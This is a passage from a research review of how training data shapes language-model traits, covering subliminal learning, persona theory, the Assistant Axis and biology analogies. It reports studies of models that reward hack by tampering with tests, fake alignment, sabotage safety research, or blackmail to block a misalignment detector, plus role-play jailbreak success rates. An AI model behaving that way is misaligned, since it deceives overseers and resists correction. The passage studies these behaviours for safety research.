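| Misaligned answers after training | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
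|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers from a Qwen teacher | 45.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Numbers from a Llama teacher | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Numbers from a Gemma teacher | 0.0% | 0.8% | 8.2% |

Llama barely acquires misalignment even from a Llama teacher, so only the other two columns are informative. For owls, the pattern held in all three models, with rates of 7% to 29% when the teacher and student were the same model and 1% to 2% when they were different models. Students with a different model as teacher still learned the number lists well.

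*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar result for a skill. A Qwen teacher learned to count letters in words and then wrote answers to other prompts. In one set-up, a Qwen student trained on such answers reached 59.8% accuracy at letter counting, a gain of 32.5 percentage points. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, no better than its control, although the same model reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

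The shared start is not an absolute requirement. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small models on number lists. (This is a different team from the Tang and colleagues who audited preventative steering.) They counted how often a student's probability of naming the teacher's animal was higher than that of every control student:

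| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo (different architecture) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these rates are well above chance, but the effect is far weaker between models. The second row also shows that the weights at the start of fine-tuning matter, rather than those at the start of pretraining, and these are the weights the theorem concerns. The pairs in that row began pretraining with the same random numbers but had become different models by the time fine-tuning began.

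Transfer between models is more reliable when the student learns from the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities than when it learns from sampled text. With the full list, transfer occurred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, those lists include the probabilities of animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss eliminated almost all transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Preferences can also pass between model families through filtered answers to ordinary questions, but Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) note in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that such answers keep subtle traces of the preference, which people can often spot.

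The upstream link therefore depends on both the data and the particular set of weights being trained. The same file of numbers produces a preference for owls in one model and almost no preference in another, and nobody could tell which by reading the file alone. The idea that text about villains strengthens a concept of villainy, which then produces villainous answers, may be right for bad advice, but it doesn't explain this case. Vetter and colleagues concluded from their web documents that relevant meaning isn't sufficient to cause misalignment, and subliminal learning is better evidence that it isn't necessary either.

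Two further results support this reading. Tang and colleagues found that numbers from teachers built on a Pythia checkpoint at step 85,000 instilled a stronger preference in later checkpoints than in that checkpoint itself. How well a model receives a trait therefore depends on more than its closeness to the teacher. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed models' favourite animal without a teacher, by training them on uniformly random numbers and leaving selected ones out of the loss. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even between those trained by the same recipe with different seeds.

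### What carries the trait

Some researchers have looked for the part of the training data that carries the trait. Zur and colleagues proposed that certain numbers are *entangled* with certain animals, so that raising the probability of one raises that of the other. Schrodi and colleagues then found that transfer persists without the entangled numbers. They traced it to *divergence tokens*, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Leaving these positions out of the loss mostly removes the transfer, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts.

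The order of the numbers may also matter. Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all of a GPT-4.1 nano teacher's answers, and transfer fell sharply. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher used each number, Pythia students kept 40% to 92% of the effect and OLMo students kept 5% to 36%. The features of the data that carry the trait seem to vary with the model.

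Nief and colleagues switched the student's fine-tuned weights on and off at individual tokens. Most of the effect came from early MLPs at the word "Qwen" in the default system prompt, which the student had seen with every training example. One student named wolves 50% of the time with that prompt and 13% with no system prompt. Tang and colleagues also obtained the effect with full fine-tuning, although Nief and colleagues describe it in their title as a product of LoRA. Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning mainly needs far more data.

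The most complete proposal is that a single direction in the model's activations carries the trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) averaged how much the trait prompt shifts the teacher's activations and used the result as a steering vector. This vector makes owls more likely in answers about animals, and it has side effects on unrelated predictions, such as the next number in a list. Filtering removes the answers about owls but leaves the side effects. Learning the vector helps the student predict the numbers, and also makes it prefer owls. Because the side effects differ between models, another model gains little from learning its own owl vector. Blank and colleagues found that steering a model with its own vector usually lowered its loss on its own numbers, but steering OLMo with its own vectors raised its loss on Qwen's numbers.

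They also intervened at both ends:

- When they ablated the vector while the prompted teacher wrote its lists, students acquired almost none of the trait.
- When they steered an unprompted teacher with the vector, students acquired the trait.
- When they reset the finished student's activations along its learned direction to the original model's values, more than half of the trait disappeared.

Students also learned random vectors from steered teachers, without any visible change in character. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report that random noise in the weights of teacher and student raised transfer 1.9-fold in Gemma and 1.3-fold in Llama. This fits the idea that accidental properties of the weights carry the signal.

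A single direction doesn't explain all of the transfer, since part of the trait survived the reset. Blank and colleagues also found that animals whose vectors steer a model well are the ones that transfer, but Tang and colleagues could no longer detect this relationship in Pythia once they accounted for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal. It is also unclear what the direction represents. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that experiments with owl-loving teachers can't show whether the student comes to love owls or only becomes readier to mention them. Students also pick up traits similar to the teacher's, such as a related colour, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026).

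### Blocking the carrier during training

Kitkana and Arora ran a blocking test on the digit classifier. Whenever the student's update pointed partly towards better digit classification, they removed that part. Accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, which is chance level, but the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before, so the block did not stop the intended learning. Because the block removed whatever would improve digit classification at that step, without identifying any structure in the network, the test is better evidence of how the trait accumulates than of where it resides.

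Liu and colleagues came closer to a test of a carrier in language models. They measured the probabilities that the student assigns to a fixed set of answers and combined them into one number, which separates a model with the trait prompt from one without it. During fine-tuning, they penalised the student whenever this number drifted outside a narrow range:

| Qwen student | Before training | Ordinary training | Drift penalised |
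|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% |
| Prefers owls | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Prefers whales | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |
| Prefers dogs | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |

Accuracy on the number lists changed by less than 0.2 percentage points, so the students still learned the narrow task. A general penalty for departing from the original model's predictions lowered accuracy by about 12 points when it was strong enough to reduce misalignment by the same amount. However, the preference results varied widely between runs. Also, 6.4% of answers were misaligned even with the drift held at zero, so some of the effect did not depend on the measured drift.

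The larger problem is that Liu and colleagues calculate the drift from the model's outputs. Penalising a model for assigning higher probability to owl-loving answers is close to penalising the behaviour itself, and would probably work whatever mechanism produced those answers. Blank and colleagues have a better candidate for an internal mediator, a vector, but they removed it only while the teacher generated the data and after the student was trained. To test it as an intermediate causal layer, they would have to project it out of the student's activations throughout fine-tuning, as Nadaf did with the persona subspace, and check that the student still learned the numbers.

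## The assistant character as an explanation of behaviour

A preference for owls is one trait, and a persona feature covers a few related ones. The broadest candidate for an intermediate causal layer is a whole character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out this theory for Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and credit the idea to earlier writers. It has three parts:

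1. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text by and about many kinds of people, so it learns to simulate many characters, or *personas*. These include real people, fictional villains and robots.
2. *Post-training*, which covers all later stages of training, selects and refines one character, the *Assistant*. When a user talks to the model, the model writes the Assistant's lines.
3. The Assistant's traits largely explain how the deployed model behaves, including in situations that post-training never covered.

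Marks and colleagues describe the second part as updating on evidence. Each training example pairs a prompt *x* with a response *y*, and training on it favours the characters who would be likely to respond to *x* with *y*. This is Bayes' rule:

P(character | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, character) × P(character)

In a hypothetical example, a model initially assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious and 99% to it being conscientious. A malicious Assistant would cheat on a coding task half the time, and a conscientious one 1% of the time. After one example of cheating, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.0099), or about 34%. But if the prompt had asked for the cheat, both characters might comply 80% of the time, so the probability would stay at 1%.

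The rule is an approximation. Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't support the strict version, in which post-training only updates these probabilities.

### Cheating on coding tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model can sometimes earn the reward without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code. This is called *reward hacking*. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported that models which learned to reward hack became misaligned more broadly. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that these models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to accept the aims of their training. The most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable.

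Jose and Stastny reproduced both results in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The system prompt hinted that the model could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising each test input and returning the expected answer. For some runs, they added a line such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". For others, they first trained the model on documents that described cheating favourably.

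They then averaged ten measures of misalignment. One tested whether the model would blackmail somebody to stop the installation of a system that could detect misalignment, and another tested whether it would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The other eight were ratings of conversations with an automated auditor.

| Training | Runs | Learned to cheat | Misalignment score afterwards |
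|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 5 | Yes | 0.25–0.36 |
| Prompt says cheating is acceptable | 5 | Yes | Close to models that never learned to cheat |
| Favourable documents, then ordinary prompt | 4 | Yes, and sooner | 0.37–0.55 |

The first two rows test the theory because the model earns its reward by cheating in both, and only the framing differs. If practising cheating harmed the model in some general way, such as by wearing down its safety training, an extra line in the prompt should make little difference. The persona selection model predicts a large difference, because cheating on request is poor evidence of bad character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the full post, compares this to a child learning to play a bully in a school play rather than learning to bully.

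Tan et al. and Wichers et al. had introduced this method for ordinary fine-tuning in 2025 as *inoculation prompting*. The educational-code control in the emergent misalignment experiments worked on the same principle.

Another explanation, which doesn't involve a character, also predicts that the prompt would help. The model may learn to misbehave only when the prompt is present, and the tests leave the prompt out. The educational-code models built on GPT-4.1 did something similar, as their misalignment returned when a question resembled the training requests. Testing an inoculated model on unrelated tasks with the prompt still in place would help separate this explanation from the one based on character.

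Second, the prompt may already make the model more likely to cheat, so training needs to change the weights less. Preventative steering seems to work for this reason. A useful control would be a prompt that encourages cheating just as effectively but describes it as wrong. If the persona selection model is right, training with that prompt should still cause misalignment to spread beyond cheating.

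Inoculation prompting also doesn't work on every model. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues tried to replicate the original study on other models in 2026 and found no measurable benefit.

Other evidence concerns traits unrelated to harm. Marks and colleagues cite a model that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned to use archaic bird names. The model then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming for instance that the United States has 38 states. Weakened safety training can't explain these answers, but they would make sense if fine-tuning had selected a nineteenth-century speaker.

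### Changing what the model believes about cheating

If training examples are evidence about the Assistant, plain statements about it should be evidence too. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

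The favourable documents in Jose and Stastny's experiment should therefore have protected the model in the same way as the prompt. These documents, about 56,000 in all, presented cheating as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests. After training on them, the model described cheating favourably, mostly held to this view when challenged, and judged its own cheating more leniently. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored worse on all ten measures than the models trained without the documents. The documents alone had raised the blackmail score, but the result held when Jose and Stastny excluded that measure.

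They suggest that pretraining had linked cheating to bad character too strongly for the documents to undo, and that the documents may even have strengthened the link. In a second experiment, they used documents to create a new association between cheating and judging actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, this model gave more answers based on consequences, whereas a model without the documents showed no meaningful change.

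The second experiment supports the persona selection model, because an arbitrary trait spread along with the cheating after the documents linked the two. The first is harder to reconcile with it, although 200 million tokens of documents are few compared with the trillions used in pretraining, and Jose and Stastny accept that a larger or better-designed set might work. Either way, the language model's stated opinions did not predict how it would generalise, so asking a model about its values is a poor way to measure its character.

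Experiments on larger amounts of text have also produced conflicting results. Marks and colleagues report that Tice and colleagues made the finished assistant behave worse by adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data, and better by adding descriptions of well-behaved AI. But Jose and Stastny cite work at OpenAI by Korbak and colleagues, who found that the benefits of similar training often disappeared after further post-training.

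### The Assistant Axis

These experiments infer the character from behaviour. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in the activations of three models with 27 to 70 billion weights:

1. They told each model to play 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost, and asked 240 questions under each of five prompts per role.
2. For each role, they averaged the middle-layer activations over the responses in which the model played the part.
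3. They ran principal component analysis on these averages.
4. They computed the *Assistant Axis* by subtracting the average over all fully played roles from the average for the model's ordinary responses.

The first principal component was similar in all three models. Roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan lay at one end, and roles such as consultant and reviewer at the other. The ordinary Assistant lay almost at the extreme of the consultant and reviewer end, but nearer the middle on the other components. The Assistant Axis points in roughly the same direction as the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer.

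When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen along the axis, away from the Assistant, and told it to act as a debugger, it gave its name as Alex Carter and claimed over ten years of experience. Without steering, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

Steering models towards the Assistant made them harder to *jailbreak*, that is, to trick into giving harmful answers. Without steering, prompts that told a model to play a harmful character succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions came without the role. Steering substantially lowered the success rate of the role-play prompts, and the models often gave a harmless answer instead of refusing.

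Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention, *activation capping*, which acts only when the activations *h* fall below a threshold *τ* along the axis *v*:

*h* becomes *h* + max(*τ* − *h* · *v*, 0) × *v*

If the threshold is 5, the formula adds 2 to activations with a value of 3 along the axis and nothing to activations with a value of 6. Applying this across several layers cut harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability, though Anthropic's summary of the paper gives roughly 50%. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by their results on such measures, so the figure may overstate the effect. The main experiments also have no random control, although steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, which makes general disruption a less likely explanation.

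The axis measures how far the model has moved from its usual character, but not which character it has moved towards. In conversations where the model first played a role and then received a harmful request, its position on the axis after the first turn correlated moderately with how likely it was to comply (*r* = 0.39 to 0.52). But the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the Assistant, and the model complied more often as the demon.

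To test whether post-training creates the axis, Lu and colleagues extracted it from two fine-tuned models and used it to steer the corresponding base models, which have had only pretraining. The base models completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering them towards the Assistant led to more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious purpose. The direction therefore had a related meaning before post-training, as the theory requires. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detect emotion as accurately in base models as in fine-tuned ones, though this is weaker evidence than steering.

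Marks and colleagues cite studies that found features specific to post-trained models. These features made up under 1% of all features in one study, and many relate to refusals and other typical assistant behaviour. Marks and colleagues also warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret. If so, researchers would find a disproportionate number of them and overestimate the support for the theory.

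### Goals that belong to no character

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains, and whether post-training also creates goals that no character holds. They describe a range of views. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and only the simulated characters have goals. At the other, the model has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. On a view in between, post-training might build a simple router that chooses which character to play.

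In one example of a router, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, who knows only about events up to 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice as a liar, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system misleads the user although neither character is lying, so a search for dishonest traits in the Assistant would miss the problem.

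There are reasons to expect characters to explain most behaviour. Post-training mostly rewards conduct that a helpful person could plausibly show, and reusing a character is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. But neural networks trained only by playing chess or Go against themselves learn goal-directed behaviour without any human text. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that much longer post-training could produce goals that don't belong to any character, though they had not noticed the theory becoming less useful as post-training grew during 2025.

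One of their experiments tests the simplest version of the operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished *user* message offering one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and stopping just before the result. Heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it favoured the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers, while its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

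A pure simulator should have written the user's line without regard to the Assistant's preferences. The result could mean that the model itself has acquired those preferences, that the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters, or that the model now predicts stories in which the Assistant gets what it prefers. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle the matter.

### Objections to the theory

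A reader of the post objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory's supporters could also have claimed success if training on such code had not caused misalignment. A co-author replied that the relevant comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning. Malice may still be unlikely after fine-tuning, but it should be more likely than before. The co-author added that the training examples introduce flaws for no apparent reason, which looks worse than ordinary carelessness. The reader conceded that the bird names are harder to explain away.

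The reply is right about the direction of the change. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of malice rises whenever a malicious character is more likely to produce the example than the alternatives are. But the size of the rise depends on probabilities that nobody has measured, so we can't use the theory to predict whether 1% or 40% of answers will be misaligned. The critic's request for surprising predictions made in advance has therefore not been met, although the experiment with consequentialist documents comes close.

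A related weakness is that the theory's explanations, though individually plausible, together leave few observations that could count against it. The theory permits different characters in different contexts, which accommodates the finding that misalignment weakens as prompts get further from the training data. When a model makes mistakes no person would make, or obeys a jailbreak that is a meaningless string of text, Marks and colleagues attribute this to limited ability or bugs in the simulation. Subliminal learning is still difficult for the theory to explain, because a list of three-digit numbers gives no useful indication of what sort of person would write it.

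Another objection is that current models are no longer simulators. A comment on Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that reinforcement learning on tasks where a model sees the results of its own actions pushes it to develop a model of itself. It would then have a central "I", as people do, but could still play other parts. Marks and colleagues offer some evidence that current models are still simulators. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as part of a computer file, much as a base model might. But the coin-toss experiment suggests that the Assistant has a special status even in text that the Assistant isn't speaking.

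*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) argues that the theory does not fully account for present or future systems, and that relying on it for safety is risky. Anthropic has publicly conceded much of this, saying it is confident that characters are an important part of current behaviour but less confident that the explanation is complete or will remain good. Center on Long-Term Risk also accepts that superintelligent systems might have characters unlike any human's, but doubts that this would make the approach useless.

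### When a character would be a cause

If "the Assistant is malicious" only means that the model gives malicious answers, it can't explain those answers. The Center on Long-Term Risk loosely defines personas as collections of correlated propensities, but traits could be correlated without sharing a cause. For the character to be an intermediate causal layer, researchers must be able to measure it apart from the behaviour it explains, and changing it must change many traits together.

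| Result | Measured apart from the behaviour? | Do many traits change together? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating and inoculation prompting | No | Yes |
| Archaic bird names | No | Yes |
| Documents in favour of cheating | Only through stated opinions, which misled | Yes, but in the wrong direction |
| Steering along the Assistant Axis | Yes, from activations during role-play | Yes, in finished models |
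| Holding out a persona subspace during fine-tuning | Yes, before fine-tuning began | Yes, but only for bad conduct |

The Assistant Axis meets both conditions for the downstream link, with the caveat that a random control is missing. Lu and colleagues computed the axis from answers to general questions, and it affected the model's claimed identity, style and response to jailbreaks. They did not vary the training data, and they left tracking how the data affects a model's position on the axis to future work. The persona subspace also connects to the training data, since projecting it out during fine-tuning prevented misalignment. However, the subspace covers only one family of bad characters, and the projection may have stopped the model from learning the bad advice at all.

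No result in the table establishes that a single character links training to the full range of an assistant's behaviour. The cheating experiments would be a good way to test this, because Jose and Stastny measured only behaviour. If the theory is right, a persona direction chosen in advance should shift as a model learns to cheat, and shift much less when the prompt permits cheating. Holding that direction fixed during training should then stop the misalignment from spreading while the model still learns to cheat.

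## The analogies with developmental biology

Biologists ask what lies between a set of genes and an adult animal, which resembles the question of what lies between training data and a model's behaviour. Several researchers who study training borrow from the biologists' answers. These analogies can suggest predictions to test on models, but they aren't evidence about neural networks.

### Waddington's landscape

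In 1957, the biologist Conrad Waddington pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a hillside. The hillside has valleys that branch repeatedly on the way down, and each valley at the bottom represents a *fate*, such as becoming a muscle or nerve cell. After a small push, the ball rolls back to the valley floor, which illustrates why embryos usually develop normally despite disturbances.

*Probing the Developmental Landscape of Neural Networks* (Hoogland, 2024) applies the picture to training. The untrained network is "pluripotent", like a cell that can still become almost any type, and training takes it through stages to a "differentiated" form. Wang and Murfet cite the same picture. The valleys correspond to different solutions training can reach.

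Rand, Raju and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of Gene Regulatory Dynamics*, put Waddington's picture into equations. If *x* lists the activity of a cell's genes, the cell changes over time according to:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = −Σⱼ *g*ⁱʲ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ

Here *f* is the height of the landscape, and *g* stretches and turns the downhill direction. Fates are *attractors*, states to which a cell returns after a small disturbance, and the passes between valleys are *saddles*. Rand and colleagues use older theorems to argue that such a height exists for any gene network that settles into fixed states without cycles or chaos, and they call Waddington's metaphor "literally true" for these networks.

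Signals from other cells change the shape of *f* and can remove a valley altogether, which is an example of a *bifurcation*. The simplest case has one variable and one signal, *θ*:

d*x*/d*t* = *θ* − *x*²

When *θ* is positive, there is a valley floor at *x* = √*θ* and a pass at *x* = −√*θ*. Lowering *θ* from 1 to 0.98 moves the floor only from 1 to 0.99. Lowering it by the same amount from 0.01 to −0.01 makes the floor and the pass merge and disappear. The cell then rolls away, into another valley if the landscape has one. Restoring the signal recreates the old valley but does not return the cell to it.

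For neural networks, the picture predicts that training has stages, that it ends in one of a few distinct outcomes, and that a settled network is hard to change. The evidence for stages is good in small models. Besides their language model, Hoogland and colleagues studied a network of about 50,000 weights that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. It first learned the best answer that ignores the examples, then learned to use them, and finally specialised in rules like those in its training data. Large models may differ. In *Embryology of AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Hoogland and Murfet, Murfet says that nobody really expects to see hundreds of clear steps in a large model's training.

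The evidence for distinct outcomes is mixed. Bracket models trained on the same strings sometimes learned opposite rules, but nearly half of the models ended up in between. Emergent misalignment doesn't fit the third prediction well. In GPT-4o, 140 examples of secure code removed almost all of it, whereas a muscle cell doesn't normally turn into another cell type after a brief signal.

### Where the landscapes differ

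The height of a network's landscape is the loss, which depends on the training data, so changing the data changes the landscape. A cell's landscape comes mainly from its genes, and signals adjust it. The loss also helps to drive training, because engineers choose it first and training then moves the network downhill. Rand and colleagues instead start from a gene network's behaviour and work out a height that fits, so the height summarises what the genes do.

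The valleys also differ at the bottom. In the equations for cells, each valley normally has a single lowest point, whereas in a network many settings of the weights can share the same low loss. The local learning coefficient measures how much freedom the weights have. According to the introduction to the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Murfet calls the usual drawings of smooth valleys "maximally misleading".

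This affects the explanation for stages. When a cell changes fate through a bifurcation, its old valley disappears. In the Bayesian theory that Hoogland and colleagues draw on, two valleys can exist throughout, and the amount of data determines which one learning favours. It is roughly the one with the lower value of:

*n* × loss + *λ* × ln *n*

where *n* is the number of examples and *λ* is the local learning coefficient. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a coefficient 5 higher. Learning favours the simple solution until 0.01*n* exceeds 5 ln *n*, at about 4,200 examples, and then switches to the complex one. A sudden change during training can therefore look like a bifurcation without being one. Hoogland and colleagues use this theory as an analogy too, since ordinary training isn't Bayesian.

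Even a complete map of heights isn't enough to predict where a cell ends up. Rand and colleagues point out that a slight disturbance can redirect the path down from a pass into a different valley, so prediction also requires *g*. The optimiser plays a similar role in training, as the contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same insecure code showed.

### Morphogens

A *morphogen* is a chemical that spreads through an embryo and influences what cells become. Wang and Murfet compare training data to a cell's chemical environment. A small change in that environment at the right time can greatly change what the cell becomes, and they argue that controlled changes to the data at the right point in training can steer a network in the same way. The equation with *θ* shows how this could work, since a small change in the signal matters most when a valley is about to disappear.

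Their experiments show that data can steer a network, but they don't test whether small changes are enough or whether timing matters. In the bracket task, for example, they replaced more than a third of the false strings. They also made every change at the start of training and left adjustments during training to future work.

Chen, Luo and Pan found that the text most useful to induction heads was spread evenly through training, not concentrated around the heads' sudden appearance. This counts against a special moment in training, but it doesn't show that the same text would have the same effect whenever the model trained on it.

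Other results suggest that timing can matter. Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT, or selective neurons in an image classifier, had different effects depending on when the suppression began and ended, although these experiments intervened on the models' internal structure, not their training data. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Saphra recalls training networks on informal social media text as a student. A natural approach was to start with more regular text, such as the *Wall Street Journal*, but she says that a simple task early in training is "poison" at larger scale. She gives no figures, and adds that early events sometimes matter much less than expected.

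In fruit fly embryos and in the tissue that becomes the vertebrate spinal cord, the boundary between two cell types depends on how the cells' gene networks respond to a morphogen over time, rather than on a fixed morphogen concentration. If the analogy holds, the effect of a batch of data should depend on the state of the model that trains on it, as it does in subliminal learning.

To test the effect of timing directly, researchers could give repeated text extra weight early in some training runs and late in others, for the same number of steps, and compare the induction heads at the end of training. Control runs would give random text extra weight at the same points.

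### Tokens as cells

Wang and colleagues, who drew the "rainbow serpent", use a different mapping. Each token in its context corresponds to a cell, and its 16 susceptibilities correspond to the activity of 16 genes. Geneticists expose cells to many conditions, such as different drugs, and group genes whose activity rises and falls together. They infer that the genes in each group, called a *module*, share a function. Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to attention heads.

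This predicts that heads which work together will respond together, as the heads of the induction circuit do. A 2026 study by Gordon and colleagues, cited by Wang and Murfet, also provides some support from larger models. It grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in a Pythia model with 14 million weights, and half of the groups matched sparse-autoencoder features from a Pythia model with 70 million.

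Wang and colleagues also report that four models with different seeds developed a similar "body plan", although different heads did the same jobs. They suggest that the architecture and the data determine the overall organisation, while chance determines which head does what. But all four models had the same architecture and trained on the same kind of text, so comparing them can't show how much the architecture and the data each contribute.

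The mapping doesn't extend to development itself. Cells divide, pass on their state and signal to their neighbours, but tokens do none of this. The serpent changes shape because training changes the network's weights.

### What corresponds to the genome

If a network develops, we might expect something to correspond to its genome. What that is depends on what a genome does, which is disputed. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) propose that the genome is a compressed *generative model* of the organism. They reject comparisons to a blueprint and a computer program. Genes don't correspond to parts of the body the way parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of a building, and DNA doesn't list explicit steps in order, as a program does.

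Mitchell and Cheney compare development to a *variational autoencoder*. This network's encoder compresses pictures of horses, for example, into a short list of *latent variables*, and its decoder expands such a list into a new picture of a horse. No single variable has to represent a leg or a mane. In their analogy, evolution is the encoder, DNA holds the latent variables, and the growing embryo is the decoder. The genome contains too little information to specify the position and type of every cell, so it only constrains processes that chemistry and physics largely carry out. Together, the latent variables shape Waddington's landscape.

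A language model has several candidates for the genome's part:

| Candidate | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | They compress the results of a long process and generate new outputs | They are the product of training, so they can't direct it |
| Architecture and learning rule | They are in place before training starts | Models that share them can turn out very differently |
| Training data | Differences in data produce differences between models | It comes from outside, like an organism's environment |

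The weights are the closest match to Mitchell and Cheney's account, but then training corresponds to evolution, and development to running the finished model. The landscape and morphogen analogies treat training as development, so combining them with this one would change what training stands for.

If training corresponds to development, no single candidate is enough, because in the bracket experiments both the depth of the network and the choice of strings affected which rule it learned. The starting points also differ. In many species, the mother supplies the egg with unevenly distributed molecules that give the embryo information about position, whereas a network usually starts from random numbers.

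Mitchell and Cheney point out that an embryo, unlike an autoencoder, builds its decoder as it grows. Each new type of cell contains different proteins, which act on different parts of the same DNA. Training resembles embryonic development in this respect, because each batch of data changes the network that learns from the next batch.

Some AI alignment researchers argue that the genome can't directly specify certain values, such as a fear of death. The genome can connect an innate detector to the nerve cells of the eye because those cells are in predictable places. But each brain has to learn the concept of death, and the place where it forms isn't predictable, so the genome can't connect a detector to it. People born blind, for instance, develop very different functional areas in the brain. On this argument, the genome can only set up simple rewards and a learning process that tend to produce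 a fear of death.

Critics reply that a crude innate detector can guide learning. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother, and then learns to recognise her in detail. The genome may also be able to attach values to older systems that monitor bodily states such as hunger.

Experiments on models partly support the argument. Induction heads form in different places in different runs, so a designer couldn't say in advance which head should do the copying. But unlike a genome, developers can inspect a partly trained network, find a direction and act on it, as Nadaf did with the persona subspace.

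### Evolution and vestigial structures

Saphra draws on evolutionary biology instead of embryology. In the Quanta Magazine interview, she adapts a saying by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky to say that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm. A model's training corresponds to a species' evolutionary history, and structures that the finished model no longer needs correspond to vestigial traits, such as the human tailbone. If the analogy holds, some conspicuous structures in finished models do little or nothing.

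The selective neurons in image classifiers are the best example of vestigial structures in a model, while the case for the syntactic heads in GPT-2 is weaker. Weight decay tends to remove unused mechanisms, so the number of vestigial structures may depend on the training method, much as the survival of a useless organ depends on how much it burdens the animal.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to a bolder argument from evolution. Because human abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards, some researchers expect AI systems to make a similar leap, which they call the "sharp left turn", and expect safety methods to fail when it happens.

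Pope replies that the human leap happened because culture removed a bottleneck. Animals pass on their genes, but almost everything they learn during their lives is lost when they die. Human culture preserves some of that learning. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, that is equivalent to roughly 120,000 updates per generation, compared with one for evolution. Developers don't train AI systems by running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and making one small change to the starting point, so there is no similar bottleneck to remove.

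In-context learning is a partial exception, because what a model learns from a prompt normally disappears when the conversation ends. But a prompt is far shorter than a lifetime of learning, and most of the model's abilities are stored in its weights. Pope also accepts that AI could advance rapidly for other reasons, such as AI systems contributing to AI research.

Pope's general rule is that if we know what caused an event in evolution, and AI development lacks that cause, evolution gives no reason to expect the event in AI. Saphra's analogy is consistent with this rule, because vestigial traits require only a process that builds on what already exists and doesn't immediately remove what has become useless, and gradient descent can work this way. Natural selection is a poorer match because it acts on a varied population, whereas gradient descent adjusts one network in a calculated direction.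 The presence of a structure in a network therefore doesn't mean that it outcompeted alternatives, as it might in a species.

### Knockouts and compensation

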